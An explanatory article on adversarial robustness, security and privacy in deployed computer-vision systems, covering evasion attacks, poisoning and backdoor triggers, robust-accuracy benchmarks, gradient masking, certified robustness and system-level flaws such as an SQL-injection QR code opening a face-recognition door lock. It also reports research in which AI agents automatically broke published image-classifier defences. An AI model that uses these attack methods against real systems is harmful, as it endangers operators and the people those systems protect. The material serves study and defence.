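# Adversarial robustness, security and privacy in deployed computer-vision systems

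## What do robustness, security and privacy each promise?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. A phone unlocks when its software matches the owner's face to a stored one, a car brakes for a pedestrian in its camera's view, and surveillance software searches hours of footage for one person. Most of these systems rely on machine learning. Engineers fit a model, usually a large neural network, to many example images instead of writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. The model then assigns labels to new images.

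Computer-vision systems sometimes fail by accident and sometimes because somebody wants them to. Stickers on a road sign can make a classifier misread it, a burglar can open a face-recognition lock through a flaw in its software, and an employer can use an office camera to record who talks to whom. Protections against these harms are usually called robustness, security and privacy, respectively. They are promises to different parties about different attackers, though people often treat the words as interchangeable or assume that a system with one has the others. The operator, who runs the system, and the person filmed may want opposite things from the system.

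### From the scene to the decision

The machine-learning model is only one part of a camera system. In *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) follow an image through four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

Light from the scene passes through a lens onto a sensor, a grid of thousands or millions of elements that measure brightness. The elements cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover them with colour filters, most often in a repeating square of one red, one blue and two green. Many sensors use a rolling shutter, which reads the grid line by line. An attacker who controls a light source can exploit this to leave stripes across the picture.

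A processor then fills in the missing colours at each point of the raw image, reduces noise, corrects the tone, and often shrinks or compresses the picture for the software that follows. Attackers can exploit the shrinking step. Researchers have built images with hidden content that becomes visible only after the processor scales them down.

The model then receives the image and returns a label, a set of boxes around objects or, for faces, a score for how closely two faces match. Further software turns these outputs into a decision. Tracking links detections across successive frames, so a car can still account for a pedestrian the model misses in one frame. Decision rules set thresholds, such as the match score at which a door opens or the confidence at which an alarm sounds. An attacker can keep an alarm from sounding by pushing the confidence below its threshold, without changing the label.

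The rest of the system is storage, the network and people. A face check stores reference photographs or face templates (numerical summaries of a face) and usually a log of who passed and when. The network carries images and commands. Guards, administrators and managers read the results and change the settings.

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) argued for this whole-system view when most threat models treated the learning algorithm in isolation. It was an early attempt to put the security and privacy of machine learning into one framework. In its traffic-sign example, a video frame is converted to pixels, the model labels them "stop sign", and the car stops. An attacker can tamper with the collection or processing of the data, corrupt the model, or alter its output before it reaches the brakes.

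### Threat models and the basic attacks

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a system "secure" means little without one, because a system that resists an outsider may not resist someone who helped build it.

Computer security traditionally classifies attackers' goals by which of three properties they break: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and outputs stay correct) or availability (the service stays usable). Papernot and colleagues apply this list to machine learning and add privacy. An intruder whom a face-recognition system accepts as an employee has broken integrity. An attack that makes a driverless car stop on a motorway breaks availability for that car and for the traffic behind it. They note that availability is a property of the system around a model and has no clear meaning for the model alone.

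An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, where they know its internals, to black-box, where they can only observe or guess at its behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the white-box assumption very strong and justifies it as a test against the worst case. The assumption is sometimes plausible, though, because companies ship compressed models inside smartphones, and an attacker with the phone may be able to recover the model.

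Capability is the access and control an attacker has. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, including control over part of the training data, control over the model's parameters, control over the inputs to the finished model, and query access, which lets the attacker submit images and read the answers. Someone standing in front of a camera has a weak form of control over inputs. They can change their face, their clothes or a sign, but not individual pixels, and the change must still be effective after the lens, sensor and processor have produced the image. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurakin and co-workers printed altered images and photographed the printouts, and an object-recognition model still misclassified them.

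Evasion, one of six attacks that recur throughout the literature, changes the input to a finished model. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, define it as a search. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a similar image x′ that the model labels as something other than y, or as a particular label t that the attacker has chosen. Researchers call x′ an adversarial example. An attacker with white-box access can search quickly by computing how the model's error would change with each pixel, then moving every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the error. Papernot and colleagues report that after one such step, a nearly state-of-the-art model misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images of handwritten digits.

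Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds, removes or alters training examples so that the finished model performs badly. According to an old theoretical result by Kearns and Li, engineers who will accept an error rate of ε can tolerate an attacker who controls at most a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training data, whatever learning algorithm they use. For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is about 9 per cent of the examples.

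A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect it. The attacker plants the trigger Δ during training so that the model gives x its correct label y but gives x + Δ the attacker's label t. Wenger and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues cite, used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in face-recognition models. The attacker must both corrupt the training and later show the trigger to the finished model.

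The other three attacks extract information. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn its design or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. Attackers often use the copy to design adversarial examples in private, then use those examples on the original. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. This can matter even if nothing else leaks. For example, learning that someone took part in a study of a rare disease reveals that they probably have it. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers some or all of the training data. The last two attacks are possible because neural networks have enough capacity to memorise some of their training examples.

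### The attacker behind each promise

Robustness, in the sense most common in machine-learning papers, is a promise that a model's outputs will stay correct under a defined set of alterations. Engineers first define the set, for instance as all changes to an image below a certain size. The model should then stay correct whichever of these alterations an attacker uses to try to cause an error. This narrow definition lets engineers measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The promise does not cover alterations outside the set or any part of the system other than the model.

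Security concerns outcomes. An attacker wants the door open, the payment approved or the camera disabled, and will attack whichever part of the system is easiest. Recorded attacks fit this pattern. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic likenesses) or presented images and videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

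Evidence from outside face recognition supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing optimal changes. The sample excludes pages that the detector confidently misclassified, but it still suggests that attackers with something to gain often start with simple tricks.

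Security has no single score equivalent to accuracy. Kühr and colleagues use the method of ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They rate an attack's impact and feasibility from one to four each, multiply the two, and scale the product to a risk level from one to five. Feasibility depends on the knowledge, equipment, expertise and proximity that the attack requires. One attack that dazzles the camera with light scores four for feasibility, because a person with standard equipment and little expertise can carry it out from several metres away. A 3D-printed object that a classifier misreads from many angles scores one, because its maker needs white-box knowledge and specialised equipment, and the object works only at close range. The ratings involve judgement, but they reflect how likely someone is to attempt an attack, which a robustness score leaves out.

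Privacy protects the person whose image or data the system holds from someone who wants to learn about them. In a privacy threat model, that attacker may have a valid password or own the system. NIST distinguishes information security, which deals with unauthorised behaviour in a system, from privacy, which deals with the permitted processing of personal data. The two overlap where personal data need protection from intruders. Engineers have long experience with this overlap, but NIST (2017) observed that their understanding of privacy risks beyond unauthorised access is less developed.

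Machine-learning research on privacy covers only some of the privacy risks in a deployed vision system. Papernot and colleagues concentrate on what an attacker can infer from a model and set aside attackers who reach the training data in storage, which they regard as a traditional access-control problem. But an operator who wants to know where an employee was at noon doesn't need to infer it from a model, because the footage is already on the server.

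### A face-recognition door lock

Door-access terminals made by ZKTeco show how much the promises of robustness, security and privacy can differ. The terminals can recognise faces and also accept passwords, QR codes and electronic passes. In a 2024 analysis, the security company Kaspersky described them as widely used, in places from offices and hospitals to nuclear and chemical plants, and able to store thousands of face templates.

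Researchers found 24 vulnerabilities in a face-recognition terminal that controls a door. Kaminsky (2024), in *Hidden dangers of biometric authentication devices*, describes attacks that use them without fooling the face-recognition model. An intruder could open the door by showing the terminal a QR code, on a phone or a piece of paper, that contained an SQL injection, a string of text that the terminal's database executes as a command. A QR code with too much data in it made the terminal reboot. The password for managing the device over the network was a number between 0 and 999,999, with zero as the default. Anyone who guessed it could download users' photographs, add strangers to the list of authorised people or remove legitimate employees.

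The table below sorts three of these flaws and two other failures of such a lock. The patterned glasses come from Sharif and colleagues' attack on face recognition, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, but the manager is hypothetical.

| Failure | Promise broken | Protected party | Attacker | Access | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patterns on a pair of glasses make the lock accept a stranger as an employee | Robustness | Operator | Outsider who alters the model's input | A place in front of the camera | Share of altered images that the model still handles correctly |
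| A QR code with a hidden database command opens the door | Security (integrity) | Operator | Outsider who wants to get in | The code reader | Risk level, from impact and feasibility |
| An overloaded QR code reboots the lock | Security (availability) | Operator and staff | Anyone who wants to disrupt the entrance | The code reader | Risk level; time out of service |
| Someone guesses the network password and downloads staff photographs | Security (confidentiality) and privacy | Staff; also the operator | Intruder on the network | The management interface | Risk level; number of people exposed |
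| A manager uses the entry log to time one employee's breaks | Privacy | Staff | Authorised user | An ordinary administrator account | What the operator collects, how long it keeps the data, who may read them |

Fixing one failure does little for the rest. Adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on adversarial examples, might help against the glasses but would do nothing about the QR codes. Kaminsky recommends a strong password and a separate network for the terminals, which would make the photographs much harder to steal but wouldn't stop the manager from reading the log. The manager's reading is not a security failure, because the lock worked as designed and an authorised person used it. Only a limit on what the operator may collect or do with the data would protect the employee.

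### Competing uses of the word "robustness"

Researchers disagree about what robustness covers. Chen and Liu define adversarial robustness as a model's worst-case performance. They include poisoning and backdoors as well as evasion, but not model stealing or membership inference. Many other machine-learning papers use the term only for resistance to evasion. Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" more broadly, for a machine-learning system's ability to withstand security and privacy challenges in general. A supplier could therefore call a face-recognition product robust, and cite a respectable source for the term, after testing it only against small changes to pixels.

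Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive systems, which classify or score inputs rather than generate content, into four classes. Availability violations stop other users from getting timely and reliable service. Attackers can cause them through poisoning or with inputs designed to slow a model down or increase its energy use. Integrity violations force outputs that suit the attacker, through evasion, poisoning or backdoors. Privacy compromises leak restricted information, and supply-chain attacks corrupt a model or component before the operator receives it. The first three classes are defined by what an attack damages and the fourth by how the attacker got in, so a single backdoor can belong to both the integrity and supply-chain classes. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a misuse class for attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on use.

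The privacy class also includes model extraction, where the victim is usually a company that wants to keep its model secret. Traditional cybersecurity would call this a confidentiality problem, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that their field has tended to use "privacy" to cover confidentiality as well. A vendor that promises to resist "privacy attacks" may therefore protect its own intellectual property without giving the people on camera any more protection.

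The taxonomy also leaves out much of what an operator would call security. Vassilev and colleagues restrict it to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave conventional cyberattacks, including those on the platform where a model runs, to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. It has no entry for the QR code that opened ZKTeco's doors. This division is reasonable as long as nobody assumes the list is complete. Vassilev and colleagues say that securing an AI system will require combining defences from their field with good practice in ordinary software development, and that some considerations may fall outside both.

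### Failures without an attacker

Engineers who build car cameras use "robust" in yet another sense, to describe a system that copes with rain, low sun, blur, flickering LED lights and unfamiliar roads. Chen and Liu call the ability to handle such shifts natural robustness and distinguish it from adversarial robustness. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

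The difference is partly statistical. Test accuracy estimates a model's average performance on images from the same source as its training data. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can have very high average accuracy and still get most images of a rare kind wrong. Bad weather produces rare images by chance, while an attacker searches for them. Suppose a camera misreads one sign in a thousand in heavy rain. The manufacturer can use that rate to estimate how many errors to expect in a year, but it doesn't limit how many errors an attacker could cause by putting a sticker known to fool the camera on every sign along a road.

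The two problems still share some remedies. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on the security of vehicle cameras and 35 on their robustness in the engineers' sense, and found that the two groups of researchers worked with little awareness of each other. They also tested one shared remedy on their own equipment, high dynamic range imaging, which can combine several exposures of a scene to preserve detail in its bright and dark parts. It reduced the effect of an attack that blinds the camera with light. They expect research on weather and sensor noise to help against adversarial patterns as well, but they tested only the blinding attack.

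## What does a robust-accuracy score measure?

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on how much the attacker may change each image, how the testers measure the size of a change, and how hard they search for changes that cause errors.

### The rules of the test

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a popular test set, contains photographs in ten classes such as "ship", "horse" and "truck". Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a change δ, also a list of 3,072 numbers, to the image x. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ.

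Testers measure that size with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each one changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, limits the attacker to altering 20, 50 or 100 of the 50,176 pixels in a larger photograph.

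Engineers train a classifier by reducing its loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker tries to raise it. For a model f with weights θ and an image x with correct label y, the worst-case loss is

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A model is robust at x if it gives the correct label for every allowed δ. At 8/255, each value can take up to 17 brightness levels, so one CIFAR-10 picture can have about 10^3,780 allowed versions, which is too many to check. Testers instead run an attack, which searches for a δ that makes the model give a wrong label, usually with white-box access to the model. They count an image as robust if the model classifies the original correctly and the attack fails. This score is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more images.

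### A worked example

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows why a worst-case test differs so much from an average one. It multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the classifier answers "stop sign" when the total is above zero, and a picture of a stop sign gives a total of 0.5.

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change takes only about 0.0003 off the score, but all 3,072 push in the same direction, and together they take off 0.96. The score falls to −0.46 and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. (This ignores the few pixels that are already too bright or too dark to move the full distance.)

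Now suppose random noise moves every number by the same 8/255, with a coin toss deciding each direction. Most of the changes cancel out, so the standard deviation of the shift in the score is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Hiding the sign would take a shift of nearly 29 standard deviations, so a manufacturer could test the classifier on millions of noisy copies of the picture and never see an error.

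The attacker's shift is 55 times the typical random one. When the weights are equal in size, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, which here is 3,072. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, the ratio would be 388. Good performance in noise therefore gives little assurance against an attacker, even one whose changes are no larger than the noise.

The same example shows how much the rules affect the result. At 4/255 the attacker can lower the score by only 0.48, which is just too little to change the classification. An L2 budget of 0.5, another common choice, allows a shift of only 0.28. The classifier is robust on this picture under these two standard tests but not under a third. The robust accuracy of neural networks also depends on the budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025),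 small networks trained to resist attack had a robust accuracy of 46.95 per cent at 8/255, 22.29 per cent at 16/255 and 11.48 per cent at 32/255.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

The attacker on the linear classifier could read the right direction for each pixel from the weights. With a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input number. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack described in the previous section, sets

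δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL),

so that every number moves by the full budget. On a linear classifier this finds the exact worst case, because the gradient direction is the same everywhere. A network's gradient changes as the image moves, so a single large step can go astray.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
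3. Move every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 during training, with a budget of 8/255. A pixel can cross the whole allowed range in eight steps, which leaves two for changes of direction.

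Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training process. Engineers look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

In practice, developers attack each image in a batch with PGD while the model's weights stay fixed, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Because this changes the model slightly, they have to run the attack again for the next batch. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

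Engineers can save money by training on a one-step attack, but the resulting model is less protected. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, one such method came close to PGD training at 8/255, with robust accuracy of 44.43 per cent against 46.95 per cent. At 32/255 on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the test set, its robust accuracy fell to zero, although PGD training achieved only 4.13 per cent.

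The linear classifier also helps explain what adversarial training changes. Its worst-case score is its ordinary score minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a model that adds up thousands of weak clues loses much more of its score than one that relies on a few strong clues. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes how adversarial training similarly reduces neural networks' reliance on "non-robust features", which imperceptible changes can disturb, without removing them. Losing weak but useful clues is one reason robust models usually do worse on unaltered images.

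### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For years researchers chose the attacks used to test their own defences, which made the scores hard to compare and often too high. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, published in 2020, replaced that choice with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

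Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 existing defences and found robust accuracy below the published figure in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. The gap between AutoAttack and a long run of PGD is usually smaller. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one large model scored 63.9 per cent against 100 steps of PGD and 62.3 per cent against AutoAttack, while a smaller one scored 52.2 and 49.7 per cent respectively.

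RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their AutoAttack scores. In its late-2020 table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78 per cent had a robust accuracy of zero. The 2018 model from Madry and colleagues, who established PGD training, scored 44.04 per cent. Four other defences scored below 2 per cent, and leading conferences had published two of them.

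*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 robust models on the leaderboard in July 2026. ImageNet, in the last row below, contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test set and budget | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
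| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Amini and colleagues' MeanSparse holds all four records, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. At least one ImageNet result is much higher than the leaderboard's best. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. It reached 71.0 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 83.9 per cent clean accuracy. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model, even with shortcuts such as shrinking the images for most of the run.

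A robust-accuracy score takes the worst case over the allowed changes to each image, then averages the results across all the images. The best CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 75.28 per cent under attack, so an attacker can make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will pick one of those. Someone who needs only one false match from a face check, and can try many photographs, may therefore have a much better chance of success than the score indicates.

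A score of 100 per cent may not be possible on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best model, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy on attacked images is about 90 per cent. In the other 10 per cent or so, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted. Their projections for larger models and data sets also level off at about 90 per cent. They estimate that reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

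### Why defences keep failing

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Their developers had usually tested them, but a failed attack can mean either that no damaging change exists or that the attacker searched for one in the wrong way.

The most common cause of confusion is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors. Suppose engineers round every pixel to one of a few levers before the classifier receives it. Most small changes to a pixel don't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The model may then look almost perfectly robust. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and find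 the errors as before. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence.

Testers can look for masking by running an attack that doesn't use gradients. Such an attack has less information than PGD, so it should do worse. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied this check to an older family of models and found signs of masking in one type but not in the others.

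Masking can be much harder to spot when a defence uses randomness. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses an image generator to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's change. According to Talluri's review, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and had run the random process too few times. When they corrected both mistakes, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs. The review also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

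RobustBench deals with the problem partly by excluding models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation each time they classify an image. Its organisers regard adaptive attacks as valuable but too slow and too specific to standardise. The restrictions make the ranking more reliable but leave out whole families of defences. AutoAttack also doesn't always find the worst case. Talluri cites a newer attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

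The current CIFAR-10 record, set by MeanSparse, warrants some caution for this reason. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained model by replacing any internal value close to its average with that average, so small disturbances there have no effect and the gradient is zero. Square Attack offers some protection against a false result. Most of the score comes from the underlying model, which had already reached 73.71 per cent, and the point and a half that MeanSparse added is less certain.

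### Can AI agents break defences?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so many defences are never tested against one. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents, language models that can run code and edit files, could do the work. They searched 612,495 papers for defences of image classifiers and found 51 implementations they could run. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. They brought the total to 75 by adding 24 defences that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had written in 2020 as clean teaching exercises for a Google self-study course.

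The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a fixed budget. It succeeded if the model's accuracy fell below half its normal level. Carlini and colleagues split the task into the stages a human expert would follow: run the defended model, make it differentiable so that gradients can pass through it, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to PGD.

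The best agent on real research code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21 per cent. An agent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, or 75 per cent, but only 13 per cent of the real defences. Most failures came before the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then managed a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

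The low success rate therefore reflects the difficulty of working with old, messy code at least as much as the strength of the defences. A successful attack isn't conclusive either, because Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings. Both models were also old by late 2026, so 21 per cent probably understates what a current agent could do. *Claudini* (2026), which concerns language models rather than vision, reports that newer agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposes automated adaptive attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. If such attacks cost a few dollars each, as Carlini and colleagues' did, researchers will have little reason not to run one before publishing a defence.

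### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given image, so it requires no search for attacks. The best-known method that works for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Engineers make many copies of an image, add fresh random noise to every number in each copy, run the classifier on all of them and take the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the top answer with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, the combined answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

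R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64.

The linear classifier shows where the formula comes from. Noise with σ = 0.5 in each of its 3,072 inputs gives the total score a standard deviation of 0.277. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies score above zero, the unaltered image must score 1.28 × 0.277, or 0.355. The shortest change that brings this score to zero has an L2 length of 0.64, which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same p can do worse than a linear one, so the result holds for any network.

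The guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than to a single run of the network. Engineers have to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Certifying one image can take many thousands of runs, which would be hard to do within a car's reaction time. Certification software can also be wrong. Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established programs that use other methods to verify neural networks.

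The certified radius also applies only to its own norm. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 makes a change of L2 length about 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.64. That radius covers L-infinity changes only up to about 3/255. To certify a radius of 1.74 with the same noise, the classifier would have to give the same answer on about 99.97 per cent of the noisy copies. An L-infinity guarantee at 8/255 would not cover the L2 radius either, because changing a single colour value by 0.6 stays within that radius but far exceeds the 8/255 limit.

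The mismatch grows with image size. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at an L2 radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level.

### Do real attackers follow these rules?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), argued that most papers on defences were studying an abstract game with no clear link to a security problem. A small perturbation budget makes sense if the attacker has to start from a particular image and change it without anyone noticing. They looked for real situations of this kind and found no compelling example.

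Most attackers have more freedom than an 8/255 budget allows. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. Someone who uploads a pirated film has to keep it watchable but can crop, mirror or recolour every frame. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. An attacker who can choose any input may only need to find an image that the model already gets wrong, without altering it. The attacks on identity checks described in the previous section, with masks, wigs and other people's photographs, are closer to these examples than to changes within an 8/255 budget.

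Defenders of the test usually reply that it is a minimal stand-in for harder problems, chosen because researchers can measure it. They can compute whether a change is below 8/255, but not whether a security guard would find it suspicious. A low score is also informative, because a model that fails when an attacker changes each pixel slightly will also fail against anyone who can make those changes and larger ones. RobustBench adds that it started with these norms because researchers had studied them most, and that robustness has uses outside security, such as making models easier to interpret.

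This defence is stronger if progress on the test carries over to other attacks, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only against L-infinity changes, yet its robust accuracy was 70.4 per cent at an L2 budget of 2, about 14 points above the previous best for models trained that way. But Talluri's review describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of these, the models did worse than random guessing.

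The score is most relevant where an attacker controls the pixels, such as when someone uploads an altered photograph to an online identity check. Even then, it does not predict how often attacks will succeed, because the attacker can make large changes as well as small ones and may not know the model's internals. The score is harder to interpret for a camera on a street or above a door. The attacker cannot set individual pixels there, so a model with a score of zero might withstand many real attacks. But the attacker can put on a mask or cover a sign, and a score of 75 per cent at 8/255 gives no estimate of how often that would work.

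## If the model were robust, how could the system still be attacked?

Suppose an operator buys a face-matching model with a perfect score on the test in the previous section, so that no change within 8/255 makes it err. The operator still has to trust the camera, the software that prepares the image, the people who trained the model, the device it runs on and everyone with a password, because the test covers none of these.

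In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues studied deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users, and they had full access to the software. They concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. Many of the flaws they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Suppose a face check uses one model to detect whether a face is live and another to identify it. If the code sends a different video frame to each model, an attacker can show their own face for the first and a photograph of the victim for the second. More accurate models would not prevent this attack, because both outputs are already correct.

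The table follows an image through such a system and lists attacks that remain possible at each point.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | Property broken | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's view | Shows a mask, a photograph or a screen | Integrity | Liveness check |
| Sensor | Blinds the camera or disturbs its signal | Availability, sometimes integrity | Shielding, a second sensor, an alarm for abnormal pictures |
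| Link from camera to software | Feeds in a prepared video | Integrity | Device attestation |
| Image preparation | Hides a picture that appears only after shrinking | Integrity | Shrinking methods that use every pixel |
| Training data or model file | Plants a backdoor | Integrity | Signed data, code and models |
| Stored model | Copies it | Confidentiality | Encryption, access control |
| Stored faces and documents | Downloads them | Confidentiality, and the privacy of the people shown | Access control, early deletion |
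| Accounts | Logs in with a stolen password or through a badly configured server | Any of the three | Multi-factor authentication, minimal permissions, logs |

### From the sensor to the database

Bright light can blind a camera, and radio waves aimed at its wiring can corrupt the picture on its way from the sensor to the processor. Both change pixels by far more than eight brightness levels, so robustness within that limit doesn't protect against them. The harm depends on the software that uses the model's output. If it reports "no person detected" both for an empty room and for a blinded camera, the guard won't know anything is wrong.

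The software that shrinks an image can give an attacker almost complete control over what the model receives. Suppose a program reduces a picture of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of eight by eight. An attacker who changes only the pixels it keeps, about 1.6 per cent of the total, can choose the entire small picture, while a person looking at the original sees mostly unchanged pixels. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out that in an attack of this kind by Xiao and colleagues, the model correctly labels the picture it receives, which is no longer the picture a person would see. If the program averages each block instead, the attacker has to alter many more pixels and the change becomes easier to notice.

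A model with a perfect robustness score can also contain a backdoor, because the test never includes the trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding a small white square to some training pictures and giving them all the label the attacker wants. The square predicts that label perfectly, so the model learns to rely on it, while still learning the ordinary clues for pictures without the square. A three-by-three-pixel square on a CIFAR-10 picture covers 27 of the 3,072 pixel values. Against a mid-grey background, it changes each of them by about 127 brightness levels, while a budget of 8/255 allows eight. The change has an L2 length of about 2.6, five times the common budget of 0.5.

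An attacker can poison a model without touching the pictures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, whose work Apruzzese and colleagues describe, did so by altering the source code used to develop the model. Suppliers can therefore sign their code and model files as well as their data, by computing a short fingerprint of each file and signing it with a secret key. The operator checks the signature before installing anything. This exposes tampering after signing, but it doesn't show that the supplier's own pictures and labels were clean.

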